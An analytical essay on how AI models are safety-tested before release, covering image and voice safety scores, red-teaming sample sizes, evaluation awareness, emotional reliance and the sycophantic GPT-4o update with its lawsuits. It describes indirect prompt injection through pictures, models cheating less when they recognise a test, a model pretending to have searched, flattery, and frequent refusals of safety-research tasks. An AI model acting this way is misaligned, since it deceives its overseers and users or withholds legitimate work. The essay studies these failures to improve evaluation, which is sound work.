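Newer models are not always safer. GPT-4o is the oldest of the four and has the highest safety score on hate, with 1.1 unsafe responses in 100, compared with 6.5 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Hateful pictures may be unusually hard to judge, because a meme can combine an innocent photograph and an innocent caption into a hateful message.

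OpenAI reused the ChatGPT Agent tests for Astra in September 2026 and found that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. The exception was hate, where it did worse, though the decline was not statistically significant. Without knowing the number of images, a reader cannot tell whether the decline is noise or a sign of the same difficulty.

These tests may also be getting too easy. Several scores were already above 99 in 2025, so a better model could hardly score higher. OpenAI had the same problem with text and replaced its standard prompts with difficult examples from real conversations. The Astra card relies on the older set for images. High scores on that set are evidence that a model handles familiar combinations of words and pictures, but only weak evidence that it handles the unusual ones a determined person would look for.

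### Instructions inside a picture

An AI agent that operates a computer may view web pages and documents as images. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone writes an instruction into one of them, hoping the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. Unlike in the usual safety test, the user has asked for something harmless, such as a comparison of hotel prices, and the danger comes from a page the agent reads during the task. The agent has to finish the task and ignore the instruction, rather than refuse the user.

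In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79 percent of these indirect attacks, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed about 2 times in 1,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 38. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so Astra may have been trained against similar ones.

Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5 percent for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, Astra's figure would mean about a 0.6 percent chance for each. But the owner of a malicious website can keep trying, changing the wording and waiting for the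 next agent to visit.

Neither result separates instructions in images from those in ordinary text, and the failure rates could differ greatly. If, hypothetically, one in ten of OpenAI's internal attacks used an image and those attacks caused all of Astra's failures, the failure rate for images would be about 2 percent, ten times the published average. That would hardly affect an agent that mostly reads code, but it would affect one that looks at screenshots all day.

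Wang and colleagues found that adding a second voice could get a spoken instruction past a model that handled the same instruction safely without the second voice. A model's response to an instruction can depend on what surrounds it, so a good score on plain text is weak evidence that the model will safely handle an instruction in the corner of a crowded picture.

### When a picture makes a model more useful to an attacker

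Text tests for dangerous knowledge could understate how dangerous a model is, because some practical knowledge involves looking at things. For example, a novice whose lab experiment has failed may not know how to describe what is in the dish but can easily photograph it.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers this kind of visual knowledge. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with an image. Each question presents a problem and four to ten statements about it, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

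LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test, better than 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. The experts averaged 22.1 percent, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI gives Astra's score as 55.78 percent. OpenAI's warning threshold for the test was 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

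Because a model may refuse questions it could answer, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct, which gives a cautious upper limit. Astra scored 63.11 percent this way, about 24 questions more than its unadjusted score. On another test, with 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the same adjustment raised Astra's score from 63.33 to 90 percent. A person who got around the refusals might get more help than the unadjusted score suggests.

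The virology score combines questions with and without pictures, so it does not show how well Astra reads photographs. A tester could measure this by asking each picture question twice, once with the photograph and once with an expert's written description of it. If Astra did well only with the description, a novice would still need someone who knew what to look for. If it did equally well with the photograph, it could supply that knowledge itself. The difference matters because OpenAI has novices in mind when it rates a model's biological abilities as High.

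## How much can a limited external test find?

Developers usually give outside testers a fixed number of days, and the testers see only a tiny sample of what the model will do after release. If a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that n conversations include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives a first estimate of how much testers can find. Here 1 − p is the chance that one conversation has no failure, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n have none.

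GPT-4o had 65 testers in each of its last two testing phases. If each tester in one phase held 40 conversations, they would hold 2,600 in total. If the model copied the user's voice in one of every 10,000 conversations on average, the testers would have only a 23 percent chance of hearing it happen at least once.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result. Statisticians usually set this limit at the rate where a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. After 2,600 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.115 percent. If 150 million people then had one conversation each, the test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 173,000 failures.

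| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Highest rate a clean result allows | Failures that rate would mean in 150 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% | 9 million |
| 300 | 3% | 1% | 1.5 million |
| 2,600 | 23% | 0.115% | 173,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 15,000 |

At ten minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take 5,000 hours. Developers can test more conversations by automating them, but they reach a limit too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method OpenAI uses to forecast how a new model will behave. They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent, which is 3/n for n = 100,000 conversations. They also warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation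 of 1 million. By the formula, the chance of seeing it is about 10 percent.

### A perfect score without a sample size

OpenAI called the remaining risk of voice copying in GPT-4o minimal because its classifier had caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice in the test, but it did not publish how many departures the test included. If there were 30, the classifier could plausibly miss up to 10 percent of departures in actual use, compared with up to 0.1 percent if there were 3,000.

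The kind of clip matters as well as the number. Suppose OpenAI used 1,000 clips, and GPT-4o had really copied someone's voice in only 30 of them. The other 970 might be much easier to catch, so the result would be little help in telling whether the classifier misses 1 percent of real copies or 10 percent. If the model left its approved voice in one conversation in 10,000, it would do so in 15,000 of 150 million conversations. The classifier would miss 150 of those cases at a 1 percent miss rate and 1,500 at 10 percent.

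GPT-Live-1's score of 1.00 on spoken hate prompts has the same weakness. It may also have been rounded up despite a few failures, since a model that gave 4 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts would still score 1.00.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula assumes that every conversation is an independent trial, so it overstates the test's chance of finding a fault. One person's 40 conversations all have the same voice, and probably the same accent and similar ideas about what to try. Suppose a fault affects one voice in 100 and occurs whenever that person speaks. A team of 65 has a 48 percent chance of including such a person, and giving everyone 400 conversations instead of 40 would not raise that chance. The formula also assumes that testers notice each failure. If they miss half of them, perhaps because the model copies a voice for only a syllable, 2,600 conversations are about as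 likely to reveal a fault as 1,300 in which testers notice every failure.

But the formula can also underestimate the chance of finding a fault, because red teamers look for weak points. Suppose a model copies voices only when someone interrupts it in a noisy room, and then only in 1 conversation in 100. If this situation arises in 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who suspects that noise and interruptions are a problem could create those conditions on purpose. Then 260 conversations, a tenth of the original number, would have a 93 percent chance of revealing the fault, about four times the original chance.

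This is the best argument for human red teaming, but it also means that a red team's success rate doesn't measure how much harm the model would cause in use. If testers broke the model in 20 of those 260 conversations, nobody could infer from that how often it would fail in ordinary use, such as when someone asks about the weather.

Williams and colleagues tested how well difficult prompts predict a model's behaviour after release. Their method takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a message from the user and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders count the bad replies. The researchers compared this simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall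 in 12 of them. The difficult prompts were right in 7, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the simulation has weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat results from difficult prompts as forecasts. The same caution applies to GPT-Live's scores on real recordings, which OpenAI says do not reflect rates in real usage.

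The simulation would also need changes before it could replace such tests for a multimodal model. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments, so the method did not cover photographs that users upload. They also caution against relying on it when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. For instance, a full-duplex model constantly has to handle two people talking over each other, but recordings from a turn-taking voice assistant would contain few examples of this.

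### What counts as red teaming

This arithmetic is hard to apply to published red-teaming exercises because the reports rarely include the numbers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and more than 100 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, which version of a model to test or what to report. Some of the six exercises had a single round, while others used each round to choose the topics of the next. One looked for risks to national security, but broader searches for "harmful" behaviour were more common.

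The time spent on testing also varied widely. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while in others, people recruited online or at a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder subjects may have gone untested. For example, someone with half an hour to test a voice model would probably get it to swear long before working out how to make it imitate a relative's voice.

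Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, though the most open one released all 38,961 attacks. None of the reports gave the full cost. Every exercise found problems, but none ended in a decision not to release the model. That may be because the developers could fix what the testers found, or because stopping the release was never a serious option. Feffer and colleagues note that conflicting interests may keep employees from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who are more willing to recommend it usually have no power to enforce it.

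*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* concludes that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". This is a fair criticism of how companies and governments use the term, but red teaming is still useful. In all six cases studied, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer, including which version people tested, how much time they had, how many came from outside the company and what level of risk was acceptable. OpenAI's later card for GPT-4o covers several of these, giving the number of testers in each phase and the state of the model, but it omits the number of conversations, so a reader can't calculate even a rough limit on the failure rate. The GPT-Live card does not give the number of testers either.

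### Languages, expertise and culture

GPT-4o was tested by more than 100 people, who between them spoke 45 languages and listed 26 fields of expertise, from child safety to steganography (hiding messages inside other data). This coverage may be narrower than it sounds, because a harm can depend on both language and field, and 45 languages and 26 fields make 1,170 combinations. For example, a child-safety specialist who speaks only English may not recognise the phrases someone would use to groom a child in Yoruba.

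If only one tester speaks a language and finds no failures in 40 conversations, the failure rate in that language could still be about 7 percent. A report that combines all 2,600 conversations would hide this. Native speakers also notice things that someone who doesn't know the language could easily miss, such as the foreign accent red teamers heard when GPT-4o spoke some languages.

OpenAI worked with outside researchers to develop tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. The tests used written questions to measure knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show whether the model refuses a spoken threat in Hausa.

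Cultural differences are harder to deal with because people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. An impression of a regional accent might sound affectionate to one listener and insulting to another. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with risks that people may disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that they thought nearly everyone would reject, such as leaking private information. If all the graders come from one country, testing more conversations will only give a more precise measure of opinion in that country.

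### Testing again after a fix

When testers find a fault, the developer retrains the model or adds a safeguard, and the earlier clean conversations become weak evidence about the changed model. If the 2,600 conversations are divided equally among four versions, only 650 test the last one. Even if none of those 650 shows a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.46 percent, four times the limit if all 2,600 had tested the same version.

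Testers need to repeat the attack that worked, but they also need to vary it, because the model may have learned to refuse only that version. If they made a model copy a voice by coughing halfway through its answer, they should also try a sneeze, a barking dog and someone else's cough. If the original attack worked once in 100 attempts, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate had fallen below 1 in 1,000.

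A fix can also cause new problems. A model that has learned to ignore a second voice in the room might ignore a carer speaking for a disabled user. OpenAI reports that two further rounds of red teaming on GPT-Live confirmed that its fixes were robust, but it does not say how many attacks the testers repeated or how many new ones they tried.

### Days instead of weeks

Testers need time to talk to the model and to develop ideas. OpenAI staff complained in 2024 that the company had squeezed its final tests of GPT-4o into a week, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing had been cut to days. A shorter schedule doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials, since a program can run thousands of prompts overnight, but it leaves testers less time to work out what caused something strange they heard, which can take days.

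In 2026, some outside testers still had only days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often share one connection with a usage limit, which they reach before completing a large test. Axios relied on testers' accounts, so the article does not show how common these problems are. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, which suggests that access time varies a good deal between assessors.

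Usage limits make voice testing especially difficult because conversations happen in real time. Suppose five assessors share a connection that allows 20 calls at once, and each uses automated callers day and night. If a call takes ten minutes, each assessor can make 2,880 calls in five days or about 12,100 in three weeks. The shorter test could rule out failure rates above about 0.1 percent, and the longer one could rule out rates above 0.025 percent. Human callers would make far fewer calls in the same time.

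Better safeguards also make short tests less informative. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release, describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. Its red teamers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, but they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A tester with only an hour would probably have broken the older model and passed the newer one, even though both were breakable.

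Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that assessors get short deadlines and restricted access because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies don't have to let assessors in, so assessors "have to stay on their good side" and risk not being invited back if they ask for another two weeks.

### The version that testers saw

Outsiders who test a model before release often work with a snapshot. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research when working as assistants inside an AI company. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so refusals reduce the number of useful trials. If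 the released version refused less often, it would take on work that the test had not covered.

The difference between a snapshot and the release could be trivial or serious, and usually only the developer can tell which. The developer could give both versions the same few hundred prompts and publish how many answers changed from safe to unsafe. If none of 300 did, the true share on similar prompts would probably be below 1 percent. A developer could do this in a day, so a tight launch schedule is a poor excuse for skipping it.

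Even a test on the same model can give inaccurate results if the surrounding system differs. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to continue conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour sometimes differed from those in real use. Differences between the test system and the real one accounted for their largest forecasting errors. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. In voice testing, the same problem might arise if the testing tool sends clean audio files but the app sends compressed sound from a phone in someone's pocket.

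Models also keep changing after release. In its GPT-Live card, OpenAI says it tested the latest versions of its older models, so their scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a system's life, which would account for these changes better than a longer test at the start.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does with users. Evaluation awareness, where a model suspects it is being tested, makes that assumption doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网, in 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

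A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where this awareness affected a decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found such a link in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

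*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used a single task. But it is an example of what safety testers fear, a model that behaves much better when it knows someone is measuring its behaviour.

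*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found the opposite pattern in how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose moved their scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

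The two results may be compatible, because the line given to Fable 5.2 also included a hint about what the test was measuring. If so, testers should worry more about whether a model can guess the right answer than about whether it suspects a test. Guessing is easy when a prompt is written directly from a safety policy.

More test hours don't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a model helps with fraud in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations with real users, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 2,600 tests, the testers would have a 93 percent chance of catching it. If it recognised 96 percent of them, only 104 would be useful, and the chance would fall to 10 percent. Running 25 times as many tests would restore the 93 percent chance, but only if the tests it failed to recognise were random. If every test contained a sign that the model recognised, more tests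 would not help.

Training a model to stop mentioning tests could make matters worse by hiding its awareness that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that suppressing this awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness led to less. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

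More realistic tests are a better remedy. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Outsiders can't normally use a company's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were accurate enough to be useful. They were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

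None of these experiments measured evaluation awareness separately in speech or images, and OpenAI's GPT-Live card gives no figure for it. Evaluation awareness probably matters little for accidents such as an unintended voice copy, which do not seem to involve a decision, but it could matter a great deal when a caller asks for help with a scam. Many voice tests use a synthetic voice reading a tidy sentence in a silent room, which a model may easily recognise as a test. OpenAI could check this by playing a model both its synthetic prompts and its real recordings and asking the model which came from a test.

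## Can tests before release detect harm from months of use?

Testers could hold 30,000 conversations with a voice model without learning how it affects people in their fourth month of use. Emotional reliance can take that long to develop and may not be visible in any single conversation. Memory can strengthen this reliance, because an assistant that remembers earlier conversations gives a person another reason to come back.

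The people most at risk are also unlikely to be among the testers. Developers choose red teamers for what they know about fraud, biology or child safety, and a few dozen busy experts may not include anyone so isolated that a chatbot is their main company. Testers who start every conversation afresh also can't see how the assistant behaves when it remembers conversations from a month ago.

While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI saw early signs of attachment, including people using phrases such as "This is our last day together." The company thought these cases seemed benign but wanted to study the effects over longer periods and with more varied users. It also recognised that an assistant which remembers details and completes tasks could encourage dependence. But it set no level of attachment at which it would withhold the voice feature, although it had already set thresholds in advance for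 political persuasion and questioned people again a week later.

### A month with ChatGPT

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional well-being. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed real usage and summarised a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the trial more fully in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*.

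The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and earned $100 for finishing. Some could only type, while others had Advanced Voice Mode, instructed to be either warmer than usual (the "engaging" voice) or more distant and professional (the "neutral" voice). The researchers gave some people personal questions, such as one about a treasured memory, gave others practical ones, such as how to budget, and let the rest choose their own topics. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

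Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", which includes compulsive use. The table gives the results Phang and colleagues reported.

| Outcome | Voice compared with text, for equal time spent | People who used the chatbot more |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Lower | Higher |
| Contact with other people | No significant difference reported | Lower |
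| Emotional dependence | Lower | Higher |
| Problematic use | Lower | Higher |

The middle column is weaker evidence in favor of voice than it seems. People with a voice mode chose to spend longer with the chatbot. If voice harmed people by keeping them talking, comparing people who spent equal time would remove that harm from the result. Fang and colleagues report in their abstract that they detected no significant effects from the conditions they assigned. This result is safer to rely on, and it also means the trial gives no good reason to think that voice is worse than text for the average person over a month.

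The advantage of voice also shrank among heavy users. People who spent a long time with the neutral voice had less contact with others and more problematic use than people who spent a long time typing. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as someone uses it more, to encourage them to see other people. The result for the neutral voice makes that risky, since a lonely person might keep using the more distant chatbot without seeing other people more.

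Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. Time spent correlated modestly with the change in contact with other people (−0.217), accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. The researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so heavy use may have reduced contact with friends, or people whose friendships were already fading may have chatted more. People who had little contact with others at the start did use the chatbot slightly more.

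### What real usage added

Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to study people who had not joined an experiment. The classifiers looked for signs such as a user seeking support or the model calling someone "honey", and no person read the conversations. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months and collected 4,076 survey replies.

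Most of the heavy users rarely or never triggered the classifiers. In the top tenth, emotional signs appeared regularly, and for a few people some signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. Most people's use became less emotional over time or stayed the same, but a small group's became more emotional. An average over all users would hide that group. The researchers could not tell whether the model or something else in those people's lives had caused the change.

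In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most of the signs of emotional engagement appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. The trial found no such clear difference when researchers assigned people to voice or text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. This is a problem for any test that assigns people to a product, because its real users choose it themselves. Nearly 70 percent of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before.

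The usage study also had limitations. Its classifiers worked on English transcripts, so they would have missed someone crying. Its survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode had started on phones.

### What 28 days can and cannot show

A trial of this size can detect a large change in the average person, so its questionnaires would probably show if a new voice made most people clearly lonelier within a month. But if one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent in that time, the trial would have only a 63 percent chance of including even one such person, and one person would barely change the average. At the same rate, 150,000 of the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT in a week would become seriously dependent.

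More than 60 percent of the recruits did not complete the study, and those who stopped may have differed from those who stayed. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so their starting level included any attachment that formed in the first few days. They did not study vulnerable users directly, and they acknowledge that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to appear.

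The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain why participants were less lonely on average at the end. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the answer depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. An hour with an assistant might replace an hour with a sister or an hour watching television alone. In a later trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, 296 new university students spent two weeks talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or writing short journal entries. According to the headline, the human stranger helped more with loneliness. A chatbot could therefore look worse when compared with a human stranger than when compared with another version of itself.

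### The update that flattered people

A month after the studies came out, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it too eager to please. The model praised people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI had changed several parts of training at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data. It had also begun rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

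The updated model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before release. OpenAI had also not made its research on emotional reliance part of its pre-release checks, more than eight months after the GPT-4o card raised the subject.

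OpenAI gave good scores more weight than the unease of a few experienced people, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial users' approval was especially poor evidence because people often enjoy flattery. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

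OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It started adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.

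Monitoring worked because the update's flattery was obvious enough for people to notice over a weekend. If the update had instead made people slightly more dependent on the model each month, monitoring would not have revealed the problem in the first four days.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its systems had detected how serious his conversations were but had not ended them, because OpenAI put engagement before his safety (Fortune, 2025). Seven more suits filed in November alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, including people with no history of mental health problems (Fortune, 2025).

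OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described serious risk factors going back years before he used it. Those referrals don't settle the dispute about testing, because a test that scores one reply at a time could pass each of them, while the family's complaint is that the conversations continued.

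The litigation has grown quickly since then:

- In February 2026 a California court joined several of the cases into one proceeding, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs.
- In April a federal judge let a separate case proceed, about a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) gives a procedural reason, that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.
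- By late July there were about two dozen suits in California, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).
- On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe claims that the company misled parents about safety, tested too little and used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependence.

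These are allegations, and the court decisions described here concern how the cases will proceed, not whether ChatGPT caused a death. Even a verdict for a family would not show how common such harm is. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and in a group that large some people will die by suicide whatever a chatbot does. The suits could still produce evidence about testing, because courts can require a company to hand over internal documents about what it knew and when.

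### Could OpenAI have studied this first?

OpenAI's explanation of the April update suggests that companies should release models in stages, watch closely and withdraw them quickly if problems appear. The company wrote that it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and that real use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. The usage study partly supports this approach. Researchers needed a product with millions of users to find the small group whose conversations contained many emotional cues, and to learn that people who want emotional conversation seem to choose voice.

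The Tech Justice Law Project argues instead that the harm was a foreseeable result of releasing products without adequate tests. The strongest evidence that it was foreseeable is OpenAI's own system card, which described the risk in August 2024, when only a small number of subscribers had the voice mode. Little in the MIT trial's design required a wide release. The participants were volunteers with special accounts, and the 981 who finished were paid less than $100,000 in total. OpenAI could have run a similar trial while preparing the voice mode for all its subscribers.

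Such a trial would probably not have prevented the events in the lawsuits. Like the real one, it might well have found no significant difference between voice and text, and it would have been far too small to measure suicides. But it would have shown before the wide release that heavy users had worse outcomes, which is a good reason to monitor them from the first day. OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for not knowing how large the risk was, but a much weaker one for leaving emotional reliance out of its release checks until after April 2025.

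### Tests that developers could run

The cheapest option is to simulate a long relationship. A second model plays a lonely user over, say, 60 conversations with memory switched on, mentioning fewer friends as the weeks pass. Graders check whether the assistant notices, encourages contact with other people or starts to present itself as a replacement for them. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was using new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but it gave no method or results. Simulating extended conversations goes further than OpenAI's emotional reliance scores for GPT-Live, which grade separate responses.

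Simulated users cannot become lonely, so testing with them measures the model's behaviour but not its effect on people. In the MIT trial, the engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but people did not clearly respond with more emotion of their own. Heavy users had worse outcomes with the neutral voice, which a simulation that penalised warmth could have favoured.

Measuring the effect on people requires a trial with their consent, which Phang and colleagues consider necessary for any experiment on users' emotional well-being. A better version of the 2025 trial would take a baseline for every measure before people first use the product, include enough lonely people and heavy users to study separately, and follow up those who drop out. It would also have a comparison group, which a developer could create by asking volunteers to accept a random start date, with some getting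 the new voice now and others in six months. The comparison has to happen before general release, because afterwards anyone in the waiting group can use the product.

The trial would be large but manageable. Suppose 1 percent of people become seriously dependent over six months without the new voice and 2 percent do with it. A trial would need about 2,300 finishers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 39 percent of recruits finished, as in 2025, the developer would have to recruit about 12,000 people. Paying each finisher $100 a month would cost about $2.8 million.

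The length of a long trial is a bigger obstacle than its cost. GPT-Live had a successor in about three months, so a six-month trial might end after people have stopped using the model it tested. A developer could instead run the long trial on features that change slowly, such as a human-sounding voice with memory, and give each new version a shorter trial. The short trials would miss harm that develops slowly after a change in the model's personality, so the developer would have to keep following early users after release.

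A trial also needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop. In April 2025 the people deciding whether to launch had a warning from their own testers and good scores, but no rule for which should prevail. A developer might, for example, commit to halting the expansion if the share of people with a high dependence score rises 2 percentage points above the share in the waiting group. The rule must account for repeated checks, because looking at the results every month makes a false alarm more likely. Any sign of acute danger to a participant should prompt help at once, without waiting for the statistics. Someone outside the product team should see the results first.

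## Testing models that generate images, voices and video of real people

An image generator can seriously harm people who, unlike volunteers in a trial of a voice assistant, never agreed to take part and cannot withdraw. For example, a man might upload a photograph of his former girlfriend, who may not use the product or know that the resulting picture exists. The person pictured may also be a child. User ratings can stay high despite this harm because they come from the people who made the pictures and got what they wanted.

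Developers therefore have more reason to test for this before release than for most hazards. Many of the faults are also easy to find. For example, a tester can check whether a model will undress someone in a photograph by uploading a picture of herself and asking it to.

### What testers have to try

Before the release of an app that makes pictures and short videos with sound, testers would begin by asking for real people by name. They would then repeat the requests without the name, because a filter that looks for names may miss nicknames, misspellings and descriptions such as "the tall one from that 1990s sitcom". Dead people need a separate set of requests, since the company may have a different rule for them, and so do private people. A model probably cannot produce a likeness of a particular dentist in Leeds from her name alone, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes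 a mode that draws on live web searches. Testers should check whether a system like that can find her photograph by itself.

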